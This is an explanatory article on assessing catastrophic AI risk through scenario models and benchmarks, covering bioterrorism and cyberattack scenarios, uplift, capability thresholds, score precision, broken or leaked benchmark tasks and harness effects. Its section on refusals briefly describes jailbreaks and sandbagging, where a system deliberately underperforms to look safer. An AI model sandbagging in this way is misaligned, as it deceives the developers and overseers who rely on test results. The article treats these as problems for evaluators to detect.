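# Scenario-Based and Benchmark-Based Risk Assessment for Advanced AI

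## Risk, scenarios and benchmarks: what each method measures

Risk assessment for advanced AI judges how much serious harm an AI system could cause, or help someone else cause, usually before its developer releases it. Most of the work concerns biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that conduct AI research with little human direction. Developers, governments and outside auditors mainly base their assessments on benchmarks or risk scenarios. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which assessors can use to compare AI systems. A risk scenario is a chain of events from a source of danger to a harm, with the actor, route and target specified.

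A benchmark score measures how well a system performed certain tasks. A scenario describes the people, obstacles and circumstances outside the test that determine whether that performance endangers anyone.

### The three questions and the risk formula

The usual starting point is older than the AI industry. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis consists of answers to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer to "what can happen?" they called a scenario. Each scenario *s* then gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list of such triplets:

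R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Without probabilities, a risk assessment is only a list of hazards. Kaplan and Garrick used the ocean to illustrate the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard, a source of danger that simply exists. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one because the liner is a safeguard. More safeguards reduce the risk, but never to zero.

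For AI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turned the questions into a product of three terms:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

The frequency term has two parts: the number of people or groups who would make an attempt and the number of attempts each makes per year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper on cyberattacks, therefore uses four factors.

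If, for example, someone attempts a certain attack once in ten years, one attempt in fifty succeeds and a success kills 10,000 people, the risk is 0.1 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 20 expected deaths a year. The risk is also 20 for an attack that people attempt ten times a year, that succeeds one time in five and that kills ten people. Kaplan and Garrick thought the multiplication misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small disaster. They preferred to rank the scenarios by severity and plot, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Murray and colleagues keep some of this information by estimating each term as a range and reporting a distribution of outcomes. This supports claims such as "there is an X percent probability of more than Y dollars of damage in a year", each of which is one point on the kind of curve Kaplan and Garrick wanted.

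A more awkward objection to the formula comes from counter-terrorism. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined a close relative, threat × vulnerability × consequence. The committee found that it works well for floods. Engineers estimate how often the river reaches a given flow, the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the losses if it does, and they can check these estimates against long records. For terrorism, the committee accepted the three factors as a way of breaking risk into parts but rejected multiplying them to calculate it, because the factors are not independent and a choice that affects one also affects the others. An attacker, unlike a river, may well switch to a different town when the first improves its defences. AI misuse involves attackers too, so the formula is safest as a checklist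 of what an assessor needs to know. Before multiplying the terms, an assessor needs to check whether the AI system changes more than one of them.

### From a quiz score to a harm

Suppose a new AI system scores very well on a biology quiz. The quiz might resemble the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark whose questions cover knowledge that might interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this benchmark as common in the industry. The system's developer can fairly conclude that the system knows a lot of biology, and more than an older system with a lower score.

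In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the developer has found a hazard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a capability as a source of risk, and a capability score as an input to a risk calculation, not a substitute for its result. The result must be expressed in terms of likelihood and harm, which a quiz does not measure.

So what else has to be true before anyone is hurt? Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through one version of the story, in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The scenario has six terms:

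- how many people there are with a given level of training;
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory;
- how often the authorities or some practical failure would stop them;
- what share of those able to do it would try in a given year;
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic;
- how many people would die if it did.

The quiz is only loosely relevant to the second of these. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. The experts whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) collected named it as one reason AI's effect on biological capability is so hard to quantify. Righetti therefore considers what would follow from two hypothetical findings together, rather than from a quiz score. The first is a controlled trial showing that an AI system lets an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's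 degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. The second is a judgement by a panel of experts that AI-assisted attack plans are satisfactory.

Righetti estimates that, under those assumptions and without further safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to about 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting, reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower estimates, with a median rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. These figures rest heavily on judgement. Righetti's 90 percent range for the starting probability alone runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent, a factor of seventy. The National Research Council considered uncertainty of a factor of three to ten, sometimes more, not unusual in mature fields.

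Righetti's estimates support the Council's warning about independence, because the AI system's capability affects two factors in the calculation. The system raises the share of science graduates who could make the virus from about 1 to about 11 percent, as the trial result implies. Righetti also doubles the share of capable graduates who would try, from roughly 0.03 to 0.06 in a million, because better help tempts more people.

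Scenarios are limited because each covers only the events it describes. Righetti's estimate, for example, explicitly excludes anthrax and state weapons programmes. Kaplan and Garrick had earlier answered the same objection from critics of a well-known reactor safety study, who worried less about the listed accidents than about those nobody had thought of. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. They also observed that the analysis of every alternative has the same gap, so the gap alone is no reason to reject any one of them. Their reply is logically sound, but it helps little with a technology as new as advanced AI, because a short history without disasters is weak evidence. A broad benchmark can help here because it presupposes no particular attacker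 or route, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that tests of general knowledge can detect a jump in performance that specialised tests miss.

### What people mean by "scenario"

Three different activities are called scenario-based risk assessment. One is building a scenario model, which breaks a risk scenario into steps on paper, with or without numbers attached. Righetti's six terms are an example. Standard ways to draw these models include fault trees, which work backwards from the harm, and event trees, which work forwards from a triggering event.

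In a scenario test, assessors carry out all or a large part of a risk scenario with people or in a simulated environment. In the biology case, they might ask novices to work through laboratory steps on a harmless stand-in for a pathogen. Assessors use the scenario model to choose which steps to test, and the results replace some of the guesses in the model with observations.

Strategists use the word "scenario" more loosely, for a picture of how the future might turn out. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes scenario analysis in this sense. A team reasons forward from the present, develops several possible futures and examines each for risks. A typical example would be a future in which a few companies race to build ever more powerful systems. The exercise can reveal dangers that nobody had listed, but it need not specify an attacker, a route or a target,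 and without them there is nothing definite to estimate or test. Scenario-based risk assessment in the narrower sense means scenario models and scenario tests.

### Uplift and capability thresholds

A determined graduate might manage some of the laboratory work with textbooks and the internet alone. Baseline risk is the danger that exists when no AI, or no useful AI, is involved. Uplift is how much having the AI system changes success, volume or harm relative to that baseline.

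The same uplift can look large or small depending on whether it is stated in percentage points or as a ratio. Righetti assumes that AI coaching raises the share of wet-lab biology PhDs who could make the virus from about 20 to about 40 percent, and the share of science graduates from about 1 to about 11 percent. The PhDs gain more in percentage points (20 against 10), but the number of capable PhDs only doubles, while the number of capable graduates rises elevenfold. There are also far more graduates, about 20 million against some 150,000 PhDs.

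The choice of baseline also changes the measured uplift. Murray and colleagues use as their baseline an attacker who makes negligible or no use of AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, compares its systems with the tools available in 2021. With either baseline, the uplift attributed to a new system includes everything that AI assistants in general now make possible, whereas a comparison with the current year's tools would count only what the system adds beyond its rivals. This uplift could be small even if the risk has grown a good deal since 2021 through many small steps by many companies.

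OpenAI needs a baseline because its framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, "High" and "Critical". A system reaches High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" assistance is help they would not otherwise have had. A system reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High system. For a Critical system, it also requires them during development and commits to halting further development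 until it has specified what they must be.

Murray and colleagues object that developers' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but none for risk. The objection is fair, although OpenAI does base its thresholds on scenarios. It tracks a capability only if it can identify a plausible causal pathway from that capability to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the thresholds don't include estimates of how many novices would try to cause such harm, how many would succeed or how many people would die, so two systems rated "High" could carry very different risks.

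On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company judged that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks that exploit them, against many strongly defended systems and without a human directing each step. This judgment concerns Astra's ability, and estimating the expected damage is a separate calculation that also depends on attackers, targets and OpenAI's safeguards. The framework's definitions may also change, since OpenAI was already rewriting it in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

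### From pure benchmark to full scenario

Few assessments are purely scenario-based or purely benchmark-based. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds, which can be ranked by how much of a scenario the test contains. Developers often start with the kind that takes the fewest resources and work up to the kind that takes the most.

**Relative capability assessment** involves almost no scenario. The developer runs the new system and an older one on the same benchmarks and compares the scores. If the new system does consistently worse on biology than one that the developer already considers safe without safeguards, the Forum accepts this as evidence that the new one is safe too. If the two perform alike, the developer can rely on the safeguards that made the older system acceptable, provided it applies them in a similar way. The test doesn't model an attacker or a laboratory, because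 the developer already judged the risk when it assessed the older system. If that assessment was wrong, the comparison repeats the mistake. The comparison can also miss a new kind of ability. A system that has learned to assist with laboratory work in a new medium, such as by watching video, may deserve thorough assessment even if its scores on question-and-answer benchmarks are mediocre.

**Bottleneck assessment** tests a single step in a scenario. Specialists decide which step currently defeats most would-be attackers, then test whether the AI system gets people past it. In the biology case, the step might be finding out why a laboratory procedure failed, and the test might compare the system's answers to virology troubleshooting questions with those of professionals. If a novice using the system still performs well below expert level, the developer can take this as evidence that the step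 remains an obstacle. This result is much more specific than a quiz score, but it depends on the specialists having picked the right step. The Forum gives the example of a system that fails a test of devising new biological threats but helps an attacker in some way that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two systems that each fail the test alone.

**Threat simulation assessment** tests a substantial part of the scenario from end to end. Novices attempt a core sequence of steps, some with the AI system and some without, and the difference in their success rates directly measures uplift. Assessors don't have to guess beforehand which step is the bottleneck. The method differs from bottleneck assessment in how many steps the test includes, so the boundary between the two is blurred, as the Forum acknowledges.

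Even this kind of test can overstate or understate the risk. Success rates may be too high because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain alone. A trial that finds no effect may have had too few participants to detect one. Participants also have to use safe substitutes for the dangerous steps, both by law and as a precaution. A perfect simulation would still estimate only the probability of success, the middle term of the risk formula. The Forum suggests using other data and structured surveys of experts and forecasters to estimate how many people would try and how much harm they would cause if they succeeded.

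## How a benchmark assessment is built, run and read

Relative capability assessments and many bottleneck assessments rely on benchmark scores. These scores depend on choices about the tasks, the marking and the software around the AI system.

### From a capability to a score

The developer first picks a capability that matters in some risk scenario, then looks for tasks that can stand in for it. The Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, as a common choice for judging how well a system writes code and uses tools on its own. Fixing bugs is harmless in itself, so a developer who relies on SWE-bench assumes that a system good at it would also be good at more worrying work, such as AI research.

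SWE-bench's tasks come from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects, where users reported faults and programmers later fixed them. The system being tested gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own repair. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that many of the tasks were unclear or unfair. In 2024 the company therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers to a task, and published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified.

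Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken, and the system gets the point only if its code passes every test. In benchmarks with free-text answers, a person or a second AI system has to mark the answers, and any marking errors affect the score.

Assessors also need to know how people do on the same tasks. They have to decide how expert the people should be, how long they get, what they may look up and whether they are rewarded for good work. A virologist given ten minutes and no internet access is easy to outscore. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as a benchmark that puts AI systems into unfamiliar games without instructions. The benchmark compares them with people by counting moves. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, needed fewer moves than the median human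 tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Next the assessors connect the model to a harness, the software that passes it each task, gives it tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, lets the model run Python programs but limits each run to 30 seconds. The assessors then run the model on the whole set of tasks, preferably several times, because it often answers the same question differently.

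Finally, they compare the score with a threshold or with an earlier system. The Forum advises that a modest gain needs no deeper assessment if the system is still far from a worrying threshold, because even a large measurement error would not change the conclusion, but this reasoning fails close to the threshold. Many developers also decide in advance to run fuller tests after a gain of a set size or after a set period of time, regardless.

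### How precise a score is

Suppose a system solves 22 of 40 tasks, or 55 percent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger imaginary stock of similar ones. The score is then an estimate of how the system would do on the whole stock, and its standard error, the typical size of the miss, is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where *s* is the share solved and *n* the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.55 × 0.45/40), about 0.079, or 8 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 40 to about 70 percent. If the developer's threshold stood at 50 percent, or at 65, this result could not show which side of it the system was on. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, and getting it down to 2 points takes about 620.

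Running the same tasks again reduces the error that comes from the model's varying answers, but not the error that comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. Answering every question twice then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

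Related questions also make a benchmark look more precise than it is. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a system that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this in real results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

When two systems take the same test, the standard error of the gap between them is

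SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

where *r* is the correlation between their scores, task by task. With 40 tasks and a standard error of 8 points for each system, one would have to lead by about 22 points for the gap to be statistically significant if *r* were zero. If they tend to find the same tasks hard, so that *r* is 0.5, a lead of about 16 points is enough. Comparing the systems task by task costs nothing extra, and Miller recommends it wherever it is practicable.

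Published gaps are often much smaller. GPT-5 Pro once took the record on FrontierMath Tier 4 by solving one more of the 48 problems than its rival, a lead that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* marked as not statistically significant. Even on a benchmark with a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap is often small enough to be noise, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces software for these calculations.

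Miller's formula assumes that tasks are drawn at random, which is an important limit for risk assessment because specialists usually pick them by hand. The interval accounts for chance in the draw but not for the possibility that the tasks are broken or of the wrong kind.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Broken tasks are common. By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault for the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the repair, and in another 18.8 percent they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. In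 one case the tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct repair would fail unless its author guessed the name.

About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, are faulty. A system that legitimately solved all the others would score about 84 percent, not far above the scores developers were already reporting.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while five engineers per task, working separately, put the number at 249. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. Others had tests that checked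 so little that an incomplete fix would pass, which inflates scores. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Since only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound by this estimate, the leading system must have passed some of the broken ones.

A company has an interest in blaming a test used to evaluate its own models. But both sets of tasks are public, so others can inspect them, and Epoch AI found a similar problem in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, which uses math problems rather than GitHub bug reports. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, yet the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 percent of them.

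Another weakness of public tasks is that their answers may be in the public text and code that developers use to train models. To look for leaks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about every task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or specific wording from the task description. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID. OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model referred to a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description did not, and named the later software release that introduced it. These findings are good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but they do not show how much this raised the models' scores.

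One way to estimate the effect of leakage is to withhold some problems from the developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI reported in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55 percent of the withheld ones. Leakage would produce the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, the model did solve more of the accessible problems, 52 percent compared with 42 percent of the withheld ones, but Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant. Because only 20 Tier 4 problems were withheld, that comparison would probably miss a small leak, though it could detect a large one.

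### The software around the model

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 99.9 percent on the same games in another. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

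The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol completing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

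Much of the press then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain.

An assessor comparing systems has to use the scores from the common harness. For judging danger, the higher score is usually more relevant, because an attacker can use whatever software works best. The Forum therefore advises developers to test for the most that a realistic adversary could get out of a system, and to leave some margin for better techniques that appear after release. A low score from a plain harness is not enough to show that a system lacks the ability.

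### Saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4 problems can take specialists weeks to solve. GPT-5 Pro held the record at 13 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19 to 31 percent, as Epoch AI reported in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent. In September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed 98 percent for its new model and described the benchmark as exhausted. Part of the last jump may be due to the June revision, in which Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, since a model cannot get full marks when the answer key is wrong.

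Cybersecurity tests have also saturated. In the Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells a different kind of testing, so he has an interest in calling the benchmarks useless. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports more generally that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months.

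A score near a benchmark's maximum shows that the system is at least as good as the hardest tasks require, which may be reason enough for a fuller assessment. It can't show how much better the system is, or which of two leading systems is more capable, so it can't support a claim that a new system is no more capable than the last one. The same benchmark may still be useful for smaller and older systems.

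When the leading systems solve nearly everything on a benchmark, the usual response is to write a harder one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026, and Astra solved two of them (3 percent). A benchmark this hard leaves a lot of room to measure improvement, but for now it separates systems hardly better than one that is nearly solved.

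### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Developers train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal normally earns no marks. A system that refused 30 of 100 questions about pathogens and answered 56 of the other 70 correctly would score 56 percent, although it was right 80 percent of the time when it tried. Even the 80 percent figure may be misleading, because the refused questions could well be the ones closest to real weapons work.

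An attacker might get past a model's refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safety training) or by training the model a little further. The Forum therefore recommends keeping a test-only version with reduced safety restrictions, and possibly giving it extra training in the capability of concern. Developers who test only the public version may measure the strength of their safeguards instead of the model's ability.

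Sandbagging, in which a system answers but deliberately does worse than it could, is harder to rule out. The Forum suggests comparing results from different kinds of test and investigating odd patterns, such as large differences between very similar tasks, but it gives no figures for how often sandbagging occurs or how reliably these checks catch it. Averaging over more runs would not help, because a system that consistently underperforms produces a low score with a misleadingly narrow interval. Refusals and sandbagging both make a system look safer than it is, so they are most harmful when a developer offers a low score as proof of safety.

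### What the tasks leave out

A benchmark can be sound in all the respects discussed so far and still have little to do with the harm in question. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Many of these test behaviour, such as whether a system produces biased or abusive text, rather than dangerous ability. The reviewers classified each benchmark by the kinds of risk it covers, how it quantifies them and how it connects those numbers to the world outside the test.

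They found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks cover only risks that are already well understood, using fixed prompts to trigger them. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar risks, and just 2 are designed so that they could reveal unexpected risks. In 166, the main or only result is a pass rate, which counts a rude remark and bomb instructions as equal failures if the test covers both. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they use. In 143, the test is a single exchange with the system, though in practice people keep talking to it.

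Yu and colleagues propose ten fixes. Three concern coverage. Benchmark makers should state which risks they leave out, use more open-ended methods to look for new failures, and treat known technical problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems. Three concern the numbers. A benchmark failure rate should be called an "observed frequency", not a "probability", and assessors should combine it with data on how often the situation arises in real use. Severity scales should be based on research, regulation or professional standards. Assessors should allow for uncertainty in the results and add a safety margin when applying them to real use. The remaining four ask makers to define the harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record exact versions of models and prompts, draw on real conversations, and keep revising the benchmark with the people it concerns.

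Most of this is sensible, and the advice on real-world frequency matters most for risk assessment. The reviewers calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in risk because of how often the dangerous situation comes up. Their suggestion of treating the benchmark failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, as a safety margin, is less convincing. A benchmark made up of hostile prompts would normally produce far more failures than ordinary use does, as their own frequency calculation implies. A fixed set of tasks is also poorly suited to finding unexpected problems, however carefully its makers revise it.

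The EU's Code of Practice turns the AI Act's duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models into concrete commitments. It lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that these developers should consider. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how many questions in popular benchmarks test any of them. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five that large developers commonly use and one that is newer and harder. Experts labelled a sample of 597 by hand, and the team used the AI model whose labels best matched theirs to label the rest. The Code does not specify which capabilities belong to which risk, so the researchers matched them themselves.

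| Risk named in the Code | Questions with some bearing on it | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

No question tested whether a system could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or conduct AI research, and none covered collusion or conflict with other AI systems. Only 17 dealt with the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 with offensive hacking. Of the 844 questions under loss of control, 813 concerned conflict with human intentions, and most of those came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories.

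The figure for manipulation is just as unreliable, but it errs in the opposite direction. More than half of all questions count towards it because they test for "hallucination", and most of those are ordinary exam questions on which any wrong answer counts as a hallucination.

Prandi and colleagues' numbers support their conclusion that public benchmarks cannot on their own show that a developer meets the Code. The numbers do not support their stronger suggestion that developers lack information about the worst risks. The study left out programming benchmarks, and its six benchmarks do not include the specialised biology tests that some of the same developers report. Prandi and colleagues also acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from outside groups. Their study does show that high scores on many general benchmarks provide almost no information about the risks that this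 kind of assessment mainly addresses.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks remain useful because anyone with the tasks and access to the model can run them again. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, documented its own hardware and settings, and repaired some faults in the testing software. The matching scores show that OpenAI reported its result accurately, but not that the result means much, since both organisations used the same partly broken tasks.

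Fixed tasks also test every system under the same conditions. AI systems have recently solved several open problems in mathematics, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a collection of successes is not a systematic study of ability. People seldom hear about the problems a system failed to solve. Their benchmark gives every system the same 68 problems, with the same budget for each problem, and records failures as well as successes. Scores on a common scale can later be used in numerical risk estimates.

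Mistakes in a benchmark are also easier to find and correct than mistakes in an expert's overall judgement. In January 2026 Epoch AI discovered that its grader had mishandled a Tier 4 problem. The change log of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI re-marked the stored answers and named the models that had been right. OpenAI could count the faulty tasks in SWE-bench because the tasks, tests and original fixes were all available to read.

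Tasks that outsiders can inspect can also end up in training data. Epoch AI published two sample problems from FrontierMath's Tier 4 and kept the rest private. That protects the answers, but outside mathematicians have to take the quality of the hidden problems on trust, and across FrontierMath as a whole, more than two in five problems needed correcting or removing.

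## How a risk scenario is built on paper

People who build scenario models start by listing ways harm could occur, and they have to discard most of the list to make the work manageable. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, went through the whole process for cyberattacks in December 2025. Murray and colleagues set out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine scenarios.

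### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

The SaferAI team describes an attack in terms of its actor, target and route. They also considered the attacker's purpose and the strength of the target's defences, but decided that the purpose follows from the actor and route, and the defences from the target.

They classified actors on a five-level scale borrowed from RAND, an American research organisation. It runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Their list of targets started from government lists of critical infrastructure sectors, and their list of routes from seven kinds of attack found in an analysis of real incidents. Five levels, 16 sectors and seven kinds of attack make 560 combinations.

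The lists needed some repair first. Phishing, which means tricking people with deceptive messages, is only one step of an attack, and a scenario has to run all the way to the harm. With help from cybersecurity experts, the team therefore worked out fuller attacks, such as ransomware and the sabotage of industrial equipment. They also merged the sectors into four groups with similar weaknesses and similar appeal to attackers. Then they thinned out the combinations using four rules:

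- **History:** favour attacks that have been common in the past.
- **Realism:** drop combinations that the actor could not carry out, such as a hobbyist disabling critical infrastructure.
- **Expected uplift:** keep a scenario only if AI should noticeably raise the chance of success, the number of attacks or the size of target within reach.
- **Duplication:** drop scenarios that closely resemble another one.

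Nine scenarios remained.

| Scenario | Actor level | Target | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages and business email fraud |
| Data breach | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Bought login details, then theft and extortion |
| Sale of access | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and software that steals login details |
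| Denial of service | OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic |
| Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | Small firms with money or valuable data | Fault in an internet-facing system, then extortion |
| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Large firms with money or valuable data | Fault in an internet-facing system, then extortion |
| Small infrastructure | OC4 | Small industrial or utility site | From office computers to control systems, then sabotage |
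| Large infrastructure | OC4 | Large industrial or utility site | From office computers to control systems, then sabotage |
| Espionage | OC5 | Defence, government and communications | Malware that changes its form, then data theft |

The ransomware and infrastructure scenarios come in pairs so the team can see whether AI lets the same attackers move up to bigger, better-defended victims. Six of the nine scenarios concern organisations with money or valuable data, and none covers the fourth group of targets, transport and emergency services.

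The expected-uplift rule makes sense for people with limited time, but the nine scenarios it produced are not a fair sample of cybercrime. The team picked them partly because they expected AI to make them worse, so the average rise across the nine would probably overstate the rise across all attacks. Adding them up would not give the total risk either. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up breadth for depth, because experts could estimate a scenario credibly only when it was very detailed.

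### A ransomware attack in stages

In the small-firm scenario, criminals get in through a fault in a system that faces the internet. They copy the firm's data, encrypt the originals, and demand money both for restoring the files and for keeping the copies private.

The team modelled the attack using general stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. They decided against drawing a typical small firm's network and tracing every path through it because no single network represents all small firms, there is little data about particular set-ups, and experts would have to estimate an unmanageable number of steps.

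The catalogue lists 14 stages of an attack: scouting the target, gathering resources, getting in, running code, keeping a foothold, gaining higher permissions, avoiding detection, stealing login details, exploring the network, spreading to more machines, collecting data, staying in contact with the captured machines, sending the data out and doing the final damage. Real attacks may skip, repeat or reorder these stages.

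The team goes through all 14 stages for each scenario and keeps one only if failure there would make the whole attack fail. They sometimes treat preparation as certain to succeed, because an attacker who can't prepare never starts, and the model already reflects this in the number of attempts. If the chance of spreading through the network already accounts for getting caught, a separate stage for avoiding detection would count the same failure twice. The ransomware model keeps the final damage stage because encrypting the files can fail even when every earlier stage has succeeded.

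When an attacker repeats a stage, for example by spreading from one machine to the next, the experts estimate one combined probability for all the repetitions. They also treat each stage as either a success or a failure. But a cybersecurity expert who reviewed one of the team's ransomware models remarked that criminals who get about 60 percent of the data they wanted often have enough for extortion. The model has no category for partial theft, so the experts have to decide whether to count it as a success.

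### Fault trees, event trees and the links between steps

A fault tree for the small-firm scenario starts with the harm, which is that the firm has lost access to its files and faces a ransom demand. This requires that the criminals got into the network and encrypted the files. The analyst then lists the ways they could have got into the network, and keeps breaking the items down until an expert can judge each one. Murray and colleagues build the success part of their models roughly this way.

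An event tree runs forwards from a starting event, such as a criminal gaining control of one computer. The analyst first asks whether the firm notices. If not, can the criminal reach the other machines? If so, does the firm have backups that still work? Three yes-or-no questions give up to eight outcomes, from a minor nuisance to a firm that can't operate. The fault tree is better for finding everything that has to go wrong for one particular harm to occur, while the event tree also covers attacks that partly succeed.

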